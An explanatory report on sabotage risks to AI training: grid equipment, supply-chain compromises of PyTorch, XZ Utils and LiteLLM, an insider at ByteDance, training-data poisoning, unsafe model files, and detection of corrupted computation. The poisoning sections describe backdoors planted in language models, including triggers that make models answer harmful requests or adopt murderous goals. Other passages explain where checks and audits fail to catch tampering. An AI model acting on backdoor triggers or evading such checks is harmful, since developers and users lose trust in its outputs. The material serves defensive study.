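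In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who took apart Chinese-made inverters had found communication devices not listed in the product documents. Over the previous nine months, they had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. A hidden radio could let someone reach the equipment without going through the owner's firewall.

The report relied on two unnamed people. It did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found, and nobody has made one of the devices public for others to examine. It also did not show that anyone had used a radio to interfere with the equipment. A manufacturer might fit the same communication board to every model for maintenance and document it poorly. It is therefore plausible that the experts found undocumented parts, but it remains unproven that China planted them for sabotage.

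An attacker may not need a hidden radio. Many inverters connect openly to their maker for updates and monitoring, and whoever controls that connection can often switch them off. Reuters reported in the same article that somebody in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a commercial dispute between the suppliers Sol-Ark and Deye.

On 26 August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, meaning the high-voltage grid and the power stations that keep it stable. The order says such equipment "might have digital backdoors" but cites no case. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), is narrower than a ban on foreign equipment. It prohibits a purchase or installation only if the Energy Secretary determines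 both that

- the equipment, its software or its remote access comes from a supplier tied to a "Covered Foreign Entity", such as a country under a US arms embargo; and
- the transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage or supply disruption, or another unacceptable danger to national security.

The Secretary can also order owners to isolate or replace equipment they already have, after considering whether safe replacements are available. The National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order Regarding Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026) gives 24 December 2026 as the deadline for detailed rules.

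The order's list of equipment includes transformers, inverters, backup generators, programmable controllers and UPS systems that support critical infrastructure. It covers these only when they are used in the substations, control rooms or power stations of the bulk-power system, and it excludes local distribution. The order may therefore cover a data centre's high-voltage substation, but probably not the pumps and chillers inside the data centre. The French attack reached its victims through cooling controllers, which the order does not mention.

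### Protection that software cannot override

The most dependable protection works without a programmable controller, so someone has to visit the equipment to defeat it. A relief valve opens when water pressure pushes back its spring. A simple thermostat can cut the power to a pump motor or rack when a metal strip bends in the heat. Large oil-filled transformers often have a relay that reacts to gas from overheating oil.

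Where a safety controller must be programmable, the operator can put it on a separate network and lock it with a physical key, which staff turn only for maintenance. The Saudi plant had the key but left it in the position that allows programming. Independent protection sometimes trips without good reason and stops the training run, and an intruder may trigger it on purpose. The operator is usually still better off with it, because a trip loses hours of computing time instead of equipment.

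Vendors need access only occasionally. The law firm WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises operators to disable remote access by default. When a technician needs to connect, the operator should approve the session, limit its length, require a phishing-resistant login and record what happens. These controls do not help if the technician's own computer is infected, as it may have been at Natanz. Disabling remote access by default also ends the constant vendor monitoring that helped the shop in Normandy. A one-way link preserves that monitoring by letting temperature readings out without letting commands in.

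Spare cooling equipment protects against ordinary breakdowns but not necessarily against sabotage. A hall that needs four chillers may have five, so that it stays cool if one fails. If all five run the same firmware, one malicious update can stop them all. WilmerHale recommends looking for such shared dependencies, including common vendors, substations and control paths. It also recommends testing whether the site can run safely without its vendors or any outside connection.

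Staff also need to be able to run the equipment by hand, as the Ukrainian crews did. A 100-megawatt hall with 130-kilowatt racks would have about 770 racks and, if each coolant distribution unit serves ten of them, 77 units. Ten technicians, each taking five minutes per unit, would need about 40 minutes to switch them all to manual control. They could restart the hall this way, but automatic systems would have to protect the chips in the meantime.

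### How long repairs take

The time an operator loses depends mainly on whether the attacker changed settings or destroyed machines. These are rough ranges, since stocks, sizes and suppliers differ greatly:

| Equipment | Attacker changed settings or software | Attacker destroyed it |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers | Hours to days | Days with a spare, weeks or months without |
| Pumps and coolant distribution units | Hours to days | Days with a spare, often months without |
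| Chillers | Hours to days | Often six months to a year |
| Backup generators | Hours to days | Often more than a year |
| Large transformers | Hours to days | Weeks for some repairs, years for a new one |

The refrigeration equipment at the Normandy shop was running again later the same day, although the manager expected restocking to take nearly a week. An AI company in the same position could restart from its last checkpoint once it was sure that the intruder had gone. If the attacker had ruined the controllers' firmware, as in Ukraine, the company would first have to find replacement controllers, and a supplier might not have hundreds in stock.

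Large transformers take the longest to replace because manufacturers build most of them to order. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for one at 128 weeks, nearly two and a half years. Damaged transformers can sometimes be repaired instead. In 2013 gunmen shot at 17 transformers in a substation near San Jose, California. The cooling oil leaked out and the transformers overheated, but the owner had the substation working again after 27 days. A transformer with burnt-out windings usually takes far longer to repair.

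The operator can shorten the wait for a replacement transformer by buying a spare. Suppose a site needs 1,200 megawatts and each transformer can supply 250. Five are enough, and a sixth keeps the site at full computing power if one is lost. If an attacker destroys two, the remaining four supply 1,000 megawatts, and about 17% of the site stands idle until a replacement arrives. The spare should stay disconnected and away from the others, since a malicious command could damage every transformer in service and a drone strike could hit several that are close together.

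## Tampering with training software, data and model files

A saboteur can also spoil a model without stopping the training run, by altering the software, the data or a saved copy of the model. Criminals have repeatedly put malicious code into packages that AI developers use, and researchers have planted hidden behaviour in language models with a few hundred training documents.

Practice varies between companies, but a typical run takes in the following:

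| What enters the run | Who can change it | Usual check before use |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source packages | Maintainers, anyone with their logins | Version number, sometimes a hash |
| Containers | Whoever builds or uploads them | Label, sometimes a signature |
| Training code | The company's own staff | Review by a colleague |
| Training data | Anyone who publishes on the web, data suppliers | Filters for quality and duplicates |
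| Starting weights | The publisher, the site that hosts them | Hash or signature if there is one, tests |
| Checkpoints | Staff and programs with access to storage | Often only whether the file loads |

Starting weights are on the list because many runs begin from an existing model, sometimes another organisation's, instead of from random numbers.

### The fake torchtriton package

PyTorch publishes a test version every night for developers who want the newest features. In December 2022 the Linux version depended on a package called torchtriton, which the PyTorch team kept on its own download site. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public index where most Python programmers get their software. The standard installer gave PyPI precedence over PyTorch's site, so it fetched the malicious copy, an attack known as dependency confusion.

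PyTorch warned everyone who had installed the nightly version on Linux with that installer between 25 and 30 December. The fake package collected the user's name, environment variables (which often contain passwords), SSH keys for logging in to other machines and up to 1,000 files from the home directory. It sent this data out disguised as internet address lookups. The malicious code ran only if a program loaded the triton component, which PyTorch does not do by default, so some people who installed it probably lost nothing. The stable version, the natural choice for a long training run, was unaffected.

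According to the security company Wiz (2022), the package's creator claimed to have meant no harm and to have deleted the data. That may be true, but a demonstration would not have required taking anyone's private keys. PyTorch renamed the component and registered a placeholder on PyPI so that nobody could do the same again.

### The helpful maintainer of XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on nearly every Linux system. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him improvements. The next year several unknown accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to take on help. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to publish new versions, and in February 2024 published one with a backdoor.

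The malicious code was in files that looked like test data. The instructions that activated it were only in the archive that Linux distributors download, so developers who read the public source code would not have seen them. On some distributions, the program that handles remote logins loaded the altered library. Anyone with a particular private key could then run commands on the machine without logging in.

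Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed in March 2024 that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the first malicious version was released. By then the malicious code had reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and some other distributions, but not the stable versions that most servers run. A signature check would not have caught it, because Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer and had signed the releases.

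Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. More than two years of patient work, and a backdoor that only the holder of one key could use, suggest a state more than ordinary criminals. This is an inference from the operation's style, and a well-organised private group could have done the same.

### LiteLLM, twice in one year

LiteLLM, which passes requests from other programs to AI models, normally has 15 to 20 million downloads a week from PyPI. In March 2026 attackers compromised it through Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that they had replaced Trivy with a malicious version five days earlier. LiteLLM's automated build process fetched Trivy without specifying a version, and the malicious code stole the token used to publish LiteLLM's releases. The attackers then uploaded two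 altered versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI without changing the project's public source code.

The LiteLLM malware looked for SSH keys, cloud logins and database passwords. It also spread through clusters managed with Kubernetes, a common system for running containers on many machines. Callum McMahon of Futuresearch identified the tampering after the package crashed inside a code editor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026).

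LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the exposure as about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's time is more plausible, because at the usual rate of about 1,700 downloads a minute, 40 minutes would account for only 68,000. PyPI compares the 119,000 downloads with the roughly 258,000 normal for 152 minutes and estimates that 40% to 50% of installations took the newest version instead of a fixed one. LiteLLM's official container was unaffected because it used fixed versions.

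Automated systems often download the same package many times, so the 119,000 downloads are not a count of victims. In August the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that researchers at Endor Labs attributed the attack to a group called TeamPCP because the servers and methods matched those in its earlier attacks, including the one on Trivy. The motive was probably money, since a ransomware group later announced a partnership with TeamPCP (Akamai, 2026).

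LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the company signed its containers and allowed only an account tied to one office laptop to publish. Attackers still published another malicious version on 21 October 2026. The company first suspected that the attackers had found login tokens in its log files, but two days later it published a different explanation, which The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises.

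In May someone had accidentally put a master key for an experimental LiteLLM service in a public repository. Staff flagged the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. In October the attackers used it to extract a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account, and from there obtained two engineers' tokens. LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule that week so that any two engineers could release urgent fixes. The attackers started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. They also changed the build process to take source code from an account called "Berri-AI" instead of the real one, "BerriAI".

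LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that the company's own process had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Anyone who checked the signature would have found it valid, as with SolarWinds. Wiz reported about 49,000 downloads from PyPI in less than two hours. Container labels such as "latest" pointed to the malicious build for about two and a half hours. The attackers soon tested stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they could use, which again looks like the work of thieves. None of these reports identifies the attackers.

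### From stolen passwords to a spoiled run

All of this malware except the XZ backdoor was built to steal login details. A thief can use those within hours, but sabotaging a training run takes considerably more work.

The attackers would first have to get onto the training servers. LiteLLM is used mainly on machines that use finished models, and malware on a developer's laptop may never spread beyond it. A compromised version of PyTorch would be more dangerous because the training program itself loads it. If the cluster has no internet connection, the malware would also have to act without outside instructions, as Stuxnet did.

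The attackers would then have to change something that affects the model. They could alter the data loader, which picks the next batch of text, so that it skips most of the documents on one subject. The model would be weak in that subject, and the developers would probably blame the data. The attackers would need a recent copy of the company's training code, which they could get with stolen passwords. An operator who finds password-stealing malware therefore shouldn't assume that theft was the final aim.

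A saboteur's greatest obstacle is staying undetected for long enough. PyPI received its first report about the malicious LiteLLM release 79 minutes after the upload in March. By then the thieves had plenty of passwords, but a saboteur would have achieved almost nothing in a training run that lasts months. A state would do better to imitate Jia Tan, or to make the malware act only on the target's computers, as fast16 acted only on certain simulations.

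In *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* (Zorz, 2026), Jaushin Lee, the head of the security company Zentera, says that most incidents still involve developers' everyday tools and package collections. He says manipulated weights exist mainly in research and conference demonstrations, but that a single real campaign could change that overnight. Lee recommends dividing up networks and sells a way to do it, but his description of the incidents fits the cases above.

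### The ByteDance intern

An insider already has most of what an outside attacker lacks. In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had been sabotaging his colleagues' AI training.

ByteDance confirmed part of this on 19 October. It said an intern in its commercial technology team had maliciously interfered with model training for a research project, and that it had dismissed him in August. It denied any effect on its commercial projects or its large language models, and called reports of 8,000 affected GPUs and losses of more than $10 million seriously exaggerated. ByteDance had an interest in playing down the damage, but it was also better placed to know the extent of it than anonymous posters were.

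In November, according to Chinese media, the company sued the former intern in a Beijing court, alleging that he had tampered with code to attack training tasks. It demanded 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. These are one party's allegations, and a claim for damages is a poor measure of the loss. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, $1.1 million pays for 8,000 GPUs for just under three days, and $10 million pays for 26 days.

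The most detailed account of his methods comes from anonymous posts, which nobody has independently confirmed. According to the posts, he altered the team's shared copy of PyTorch, stopped other people's jobs at random and hid malicious code in checkpoint files. He also allegedly attended the meetings where colleagues tried to find the fault, and then adapted his attacks. He reportedly denied responsibility.

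The methods are technically plausible, and most would look like ordinary faults. Nothing in the case points to a state, but a state could bribe someone with the same access or place its own agent in such a job. An operator can require a second person to approve changes to shared software, let each team write only to its own checkpoints, and keep logs that users cannot edit. These rules slow research, so a company may apply them to its main models but not to experimental projects.

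### 250 documents

Language models learn largely from text on the public web, so an outsider can influence the training data without breaking into any system. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of the data, such as 0.1%, which became an impractical amount of text as data sets grew. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

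They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each size received about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data amount. They trained each combination three times with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models.

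A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until it met the trigger, and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 50 means the text is about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

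With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked on every size of model, and perplexity rose by more than 200. A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so the share of the 13-billion-parameter model's data was

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

This model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one and still learned the trigger from the same number of poisoned documents. This is probably because ordinary text never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract the poisoned documents. Larger models also learn from fewer examples.

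For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, an attacker who needed 0.1% of the data would have to place almost 9 million documents of this length, compared with 250 if the number needed stays constant. It is unknown whether the number stays constant at that scale, since the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters.

Getting 250 documents into a data set looks feasible. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself at predictable times, so an attacker who edits a page just before it is copied can get the edit into the copy, even if a volunteer removes it minutes later. That 6.5% would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training data set, or some 1,700 times the share of poisoned data in the study.

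### Subtler behaviour and later training

Making a model produce gibberish when it reads a trigger phrase would be a modest form of sabotage. An attacker could put the phrase on web pages or in emails to stop a rival's model from processing them, but the victims would notice and could filter out the phrase. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during training.

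They also tested more controlled behaviour. In one experiment, they resumed training a half-finished model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned two finished models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, by training them further on a small set of examples. These models learned to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. In both experiments, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For Llama, mixing in 100,000 clean examples instead of 1,000 made little difference.

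A team led by Jan Betley went further in December 2025, in experiments mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The team fine-tuned a model to pursue the benevolent goals of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When told that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot instead. No training example contained this behaviour, so searching the data for it would have found nothing. However, the attackers in this scenario control the fine-tuning data, which companies guard more closely than text from the web.

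After training a commercial model on web text, developers train it further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive this stage, and they describe the earlier evidence as inconclusive. One team found that backdoors triggered by gibberish survived it in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another team, at Anthropic, taught models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws if it gave 2024. Safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models, but the researchers had not planted it through web text.

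Continued training on clean text weakened the switch to German, but slowly and unevenly. Poisoned text used early in a training run therefore probably has less effect than the same text used near the end.

Help Net Security concludes from the finding about constant numbers of poisoned documents that contaminating a rival's data is a method of sabotage that takes few resources. This is fair for a backdoor with a rare trigger, but it doesn't follow for making a model worse at mathematics in general. The poisoned documents would then have to compete with millions of correct ones on the same subject, so their share of the data would matter again. The article describes work by University of Maryland and Sandia researchers, who left poisoning out of their model of rivalry between states, for later study.

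### Fixed versions and waiting periods

The first defence for software is pinning, which means specifying the exact version to install. A good lock file also records each package's hash, so the installer will reject a different file with the same name and version. This check would have rejected the fake torchtriton. Containers also need to be pinned by hash, rather than by a label such as "latest".

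Pinning does not help if the pinned version is already malicious. PyPI therefore recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing a new release. Both LiteLLM attacks lasted only hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided them. It would not have stopped the XZ backdoor, which remained undiscovered for almost five weeks. The waiting period needs an exception for security patches.

If everybody waited three days before installing a new package, fewer users would notice a problem during that time. The March malware in LiteLLM was discovered because it crashed on somebody's computer. Companies and volunteers also scan new packages automatically, and a general waiting period would depend heavily on those scans.

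An isolated cluster usually gets its packages from an internal copy of PyPI. The copy shields the cluster from sudden changes outside, but it also keeps a malicious package after PyPI has withdrawn it. Somebody has to check the list of withdrawn packages and delete them from the copy by hand or with a tool.

### Records of where data came from

The equivalent of a lock file for data is a record of each document's source, collection date and hash, and of the training steps that used it. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of 15 billion documents take up 480 gigabytes, far less than the documents themselves.

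A hash recorded when a company collects a document reveals whether anyone has altered it since. This matters for data sets that list only web addresses and leave each user to download the content separately. Carlini and his colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could buy expired domains on such a list and put new content on them. They could have controlled 0.01% of some large image collections for about $60. Checking downloads against hashes made when the list was compiled would expose the switch, but it would also reject many pages that had changed for innocent reasons.

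The record can't show whether a document was poisoned to begin with, so developers use filters to check. A filter that removes low-quality text would probably catch hundreds of random tokens in a row, but it is much less likely to catch poison written as normal prose. Removing duplicates helps if the attacker has posted the same text many times, but a careful attacker will vary it.

### Model files that can run code

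Python programmers often save models in a format called pickle, which PyTorch has long used for checkpoints. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these instructions can call other functions. Opening a stranger's file can therefore run the stranger's code with the user's permissions. This makes the anonymous claim about malicious checkpoints at ByteDance believable.

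Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default blocked calls to arbitrary functions when loading a file. Earlier versions offered the same restriction as an option, but a flaw made public in April 2025 let attackers bypass it. A format that contains no instructions is safer. A file in Safetensors, a format from the AI company Hugging Face, consists of a short table of names, sizes and positions followed by the model's numbers, so the program that opens it only has to copy the numbers into memory.

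Some published models come with their own Python files, which can be malicious whatever format the weights are in. A safe format also can't prevent a backdoor in the weights, because backdoored weights are still ordinary numbers.

### Signed models and checkpoints

To sign a large model, which is stored in many files, the developer hashes each file and signs the list of hashes. Anyone who loads the model can then check that no file is missing or altered. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released a tool for this with help from Google and NVIDIA. A training cluster can sign every checkpoint the same way, which would reveal whether anyone had altered the weights in storage.

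The signing key then becomes a target. In November 2026 LiteLLM switched to a signing method that has no permanent key to steal. For each release, the build process proves its identity to a certificate authority, receives a certificate valid for a few minutes, signs the files and records the signature in a public log. But if attackers take over the build process itself, as they did in October, the authority will issue them a certificate too.

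### A valid signature on a poisoned model

Suppose a company trains a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens, as in the study, and processes 4 million tokens per step, so the run takes 65,000 steps. An attacker has spread 250 poisoned documents across the web, and the company has collected them all. If they are spread evenly through the training data, the model trains on one about every 260 steps.

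1. **Collection.** The company hashes the documents and signs the list of hashes. The list is accurate, since it describes the files exactly as they arrived.
2. **Training.** The software is genuine and the chips work properly. They calculate the correct gradients for the poisoned text, so recomputing the steps elsewhere would give the same weights.
3. **Signing.** After step 65,000 the cluster writes the final checkpoint. The signing service hashes it and signs the hash with a key that nobody has stolen.
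4. **Use.** A server checks the signature and the certificate before it loads the model. Both are valid, and the model produces gibberish the first time a user enters the trigger.

Every check worked as designed, but the poison was already in the weights. Other kinds of tampering give different results:

| What happens | Does checking the checkpoint's signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Somebody changes a weight in storage after signing | Yes |
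| Somebody replaces the newest checkpoint with an older signed one | Only if the signed list includes the step number and the server checks it |
| Malware changes weights in memory before signing | No |
| Somebody replaces documents between collection and training | No, but checking the documents' hashes does |
| An attacker publishes poisoned documents before collection | No |

Once the company learns of the trigger, it can use its data records to find the 250 documents that contain the phrase and look up when the model was trained on them. Because the documents are spread evenly through the run, the last clean checkpoint is from around step 200, and the company would have to repeat almost the whole run. If they had all come from one source first used at step 60,000, it could have returned to the checkpoint from just before that, removed the documents and repeated 5,000 steps, about 8% of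 the run. Instead of restarting, the company could continue training on clean text and hope that the behaviour fades, but it would have to test for the trigger afterwards, and it could not test for a second trigger that it does not know about.

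## Detecting corrupted computation during training

A checkpoint's signature can't show whether the chips calculated its weights correctly. To find out, an operator has to examine the computation itself and then distinguish sabotage from the ordinary faults that disrupt large training runs every day.

### How often training goes wrong by accident

The best-known figures on interruptions to AI training date from 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta's training of a large language model on up to 16,384 GPUs stopped 466 times in 54 days, 419 of them unexpectedly. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

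With eight GPUs per server, that is about 3.8 unexpected stops a day for every 1,000 servers. Salpekar and colleagues report a rate of 2.3 for a newer Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The servers were more reliable, but the job used twice as many, so it still stopped about nine times a day. Of the 678 stops, GPU memory caused 23% and cooling caused only two. A series of cooling failures would therefore stand out in a way that a few extra memory faults would not.

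Even very reliable parts fail often in such numbers. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 network links and each lasts five years on average, or 43,800 hours. Some link then fails every

43,800 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.44 hours

or about 26 minutes. *MCCL* (2026), a study of communication between GPUs, cites an estimate of this kind.

Silent data corruption, a wrong result that hardware or software produces without reporting an error, is rarer but much harder to notice. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, gives an expected rate of one event every week or two. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detection system that ran at ByteDance for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. At that rate of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have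 one about every eight days, which fits Google's estimate, and a cluster of 100,000 would have more than one a day.

Testing new chips is not enough to prevent corrupted computation, because chips wear out. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment had caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared about a year after installation. The GPUs' temperatures, clock speeds and error logs looked normal.

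These accidents follow a pattern that helps distinguish them from sabotage. A faulty chip tends to go wrong repeatedly while its neighbours work properly. In Meta's job, seven servers accounted for all 37 stops that Salpekar and colleagues attributed to silent corruption or other numerical errors. An operator can therefore narrow down the cause by moving the same work to another server. If the error stays with the old server, the hardware or firmware is probably at fault, and if it follows the work, the cause is more likely to be the software or data. Sabotaged firmware on a single server would still look like a hardware fault in this test.

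### What faulty machines do to a model

The most direct evidence comes from Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They paired each of 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy one. Both servers in a pair trained the same model on the same data, using software that made healthy servers produce bit-identical results, so any difference had to come from the fault.

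First they measured the damage within single steps, copying the healthy server's weights to the faulty one after each step so that errors could not build up. They compared the faulty gradient g′ with the correct gradient g:

relative error = ‖g′ − g‖ ÷ ‖g‖

The bars stand for the length of the gradient, treated as one long vector. In the worst step on the worst server, the relative error was 5.1%. On most servers it never exceeded 2%.

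Ma and colleagues then let the errors accumulate. The loss on every faulty server stayed almost identical to the loss on the healthy one, but the weights drifted apart. One server made no errors for about 450 steps, then its model also drifted quickly. How fast a model drifted had little to do with how many errors its server made. They conclude that an error mainly puts training on a different path, and that training itself then moves the two models further apart.

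A faulty server can change a model's weights without making the model worse. In another experiment, the team fine-tuned Mistral 7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the faulty servers produced models about as good as the healthy server's, and their answers differed no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on one server the loss jumped near the end of training, and the finished model scored zero on a test where the healthy server's model scored 91%. The same server produced good models for other tasks.

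Random faults usually do little harm but are occasionally disastrous. A saboteur, however, can choose where to introduce errors. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits at different points in the calculations of two small models. Errors in most places made the loss jump, but the effect faded. Errors in the part of the model that decides which earlier words matter for the next one barely moved the loss when they occurred, yet left the largest difference at the end. The models had only about 130 million weights, and nobody has shown that the result holds for a large model. If it does, an attacker would do the most lasting damage by targeting this part of the model, and the loss curve would barely change when the errors occurred.

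### What each check can detect

Operators can tell that a training run has stopped without a special detector, but they need a way to find the machine responsible. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures that made training hang, and their diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8% of them. The tool could not show whether a fault was deliberate.

Slow machines take more effort to find. *GUARD*, a study of such machines, finds that ordinary health checks often miss them because the checks test whether a server gives correct results, not how fast it works. Meta's tool looks for the GPUs that reach each exchange of gradients last. Small slowdowns also have innocent causes. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day because the GPUs ran slower in the midday heat. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a case in which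 GPUs slowed down after a diagnostic program accidentally removed a setting that held them at a fixed speed. A saboteur who slowed a 100-day run by 1% would delay it by a day and could easily escape notice.

The **loss curve** is the easiest check for wrong results and one of the weakest. Zheng and colleagues added artificial errors to a training run, and monitoring the loss caught 16% of them, on average 127 steps later. Monitoring the size of the gradients caught 17%, on average 109 steps later. The loss and the gradient size each combine the results of billions of calculations, so a small error barely changes either.

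**Machine self-tests** run a standard calculation and compare the result with the known answer. Zheng and colleagues found that the usual tools caught 20–30% of GPUs with confirmed faults. Lei and colleagues found that the manufacturer's tests caught two of eight faulty machines, although their paper cites an earlier ByteDance figure of about 70%. The eight had already passed similar tests before entering service, which biases the comparison against the tests. Many faulty chips fail only on certain inputs, and even then not every time. On one faulty GPU, only one of 50 identical training runs went wrong. Self-tests are even less useful against malware, which can stay inactive during a test.

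**Comparison between replicas** is much stronger. The copies of the model normally process different text, so their gradients should differ even when nothing is wrong. When something looks wrong, ByteDance's system SDCHunter splits the cluster in half, replays training steps on both halves with the same text, and compares hashes of the results. It needs fewer than 100 replayed steps, slows them by less than 4%, and lets training resume within an hour. It caught 91% of the artificial errors and every GPU with a confirmed fault, though that count excludes any faults that no method found.

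Ma and colleagues suggest doing this continuously by adding a replica that repeats the work of a different replica at each step. In a cluster with 20 replicas, this would require about 5% more hardware and check each replica once every 20 steps.

**Held-out evaluations** test the model on questions that were not in its training data. Meta discovered some of its silent corruption this way. The weakness is statistical. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error of that score is

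√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

so a model that has become one point worse may look unchanged. With 10,000 questions the error falls to 0.4 points. More questions don't help against a backdoor unless one of them happens to contain the trigger.

| Check | Stopped run | Slowed run | Slightly worse model | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed monitoring | Yes | Usually, if the loss exceeds normal variation | No | No |
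| Loss curve | Yes | No | Only with a reliable forecast | No |
| Gradient statistics | Yes | No | Sometimes | Very unlikely |
| Machine self-tests | Can find a broken machine | Rarely | If a faulty chip is the cause | No |
| Comparison between replicas | Not needed | Only if it records times | Yes, if the replicas differ | Only if tampered computation planted it |
| Held-out evaluations | No | No | If the drop exceeds the statistical error | Only with the trigger |

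None of these checks reliably detects a backdoor that comes from poisoned data.

### Recomputing a random sample of steps

An operator can check the arithmetic directly by repeating some of the steps on another machine. If he picks a fraction f of all steps at random and the attacker has corrupted k of them, each corrupted step escapes with probability 1 − f. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

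1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 300, this is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

or about 95%. The chance depends heavily on how many steps the attacker needs:

| Corrupted steps | 0.1% of steps recomputed | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 30 | 3% | 26% | 79% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The audit therefore works best against sabotage that gradually degrades a model over hundreds of steps, and it is weak against a one-time change to the weights. The operator can detect such a change with little extra compute by hashing the weights at the end of each step and checking that the next step starts from the same weights.

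The formula assumes that the attacker cannot predict, and so avoid, the steps the operator will check. Ordinary checkpoints make corruption harder to catch, because an operator who saves one every 100 steps can only repeat whole stretches of 100. An attacker who corrupts 300 steps in a row touches at most four stretches, so a 1% sample of stretches has only about a 4% chance of including a corrupted one. Saving the model after every step solves this problem and also hides which steps the operator will check. In the ByteDance infrastructure study, saving after every step reduced efficiency by only 0.71%, but keeping every copy until the audit would take a lot of storage.

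The 95% figure also assumes that the audit repeats the whole step. If the operator saves money by repeating only one in 20 replicas' shares of the step, and the attacker has tampered with only one replica, f falls from 1% to 0.05% and the chance of catching the attacker falls from 95% to 14%.

The checking machine must be uncompromised, and the error must be larger than the normal numerical variation between two uncorrupted calculations. If half of the corrupted steps are too close to the correct result to tell apart, the effective f is 0.5% and the chance of detection falls to 78%, and if all of them are that close, the chance is zero.

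### Why two honest runs differ

Two healthy clusters can train the same model on the same data and still get slightly different weights. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but their results also depend on the order.

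A GPU divides a long sum among many small processors and often adds their results in the order they finish, which varies from run to run. The order can also vary when gradients from different GPUs are added together. Zheng and colleagues note that a failed network card can make the communication library choose another route through the cluster, which changes the order of addition. They also found that moving a training job from 64 GPUs to 128 changed the loss more than a defective GPU did.

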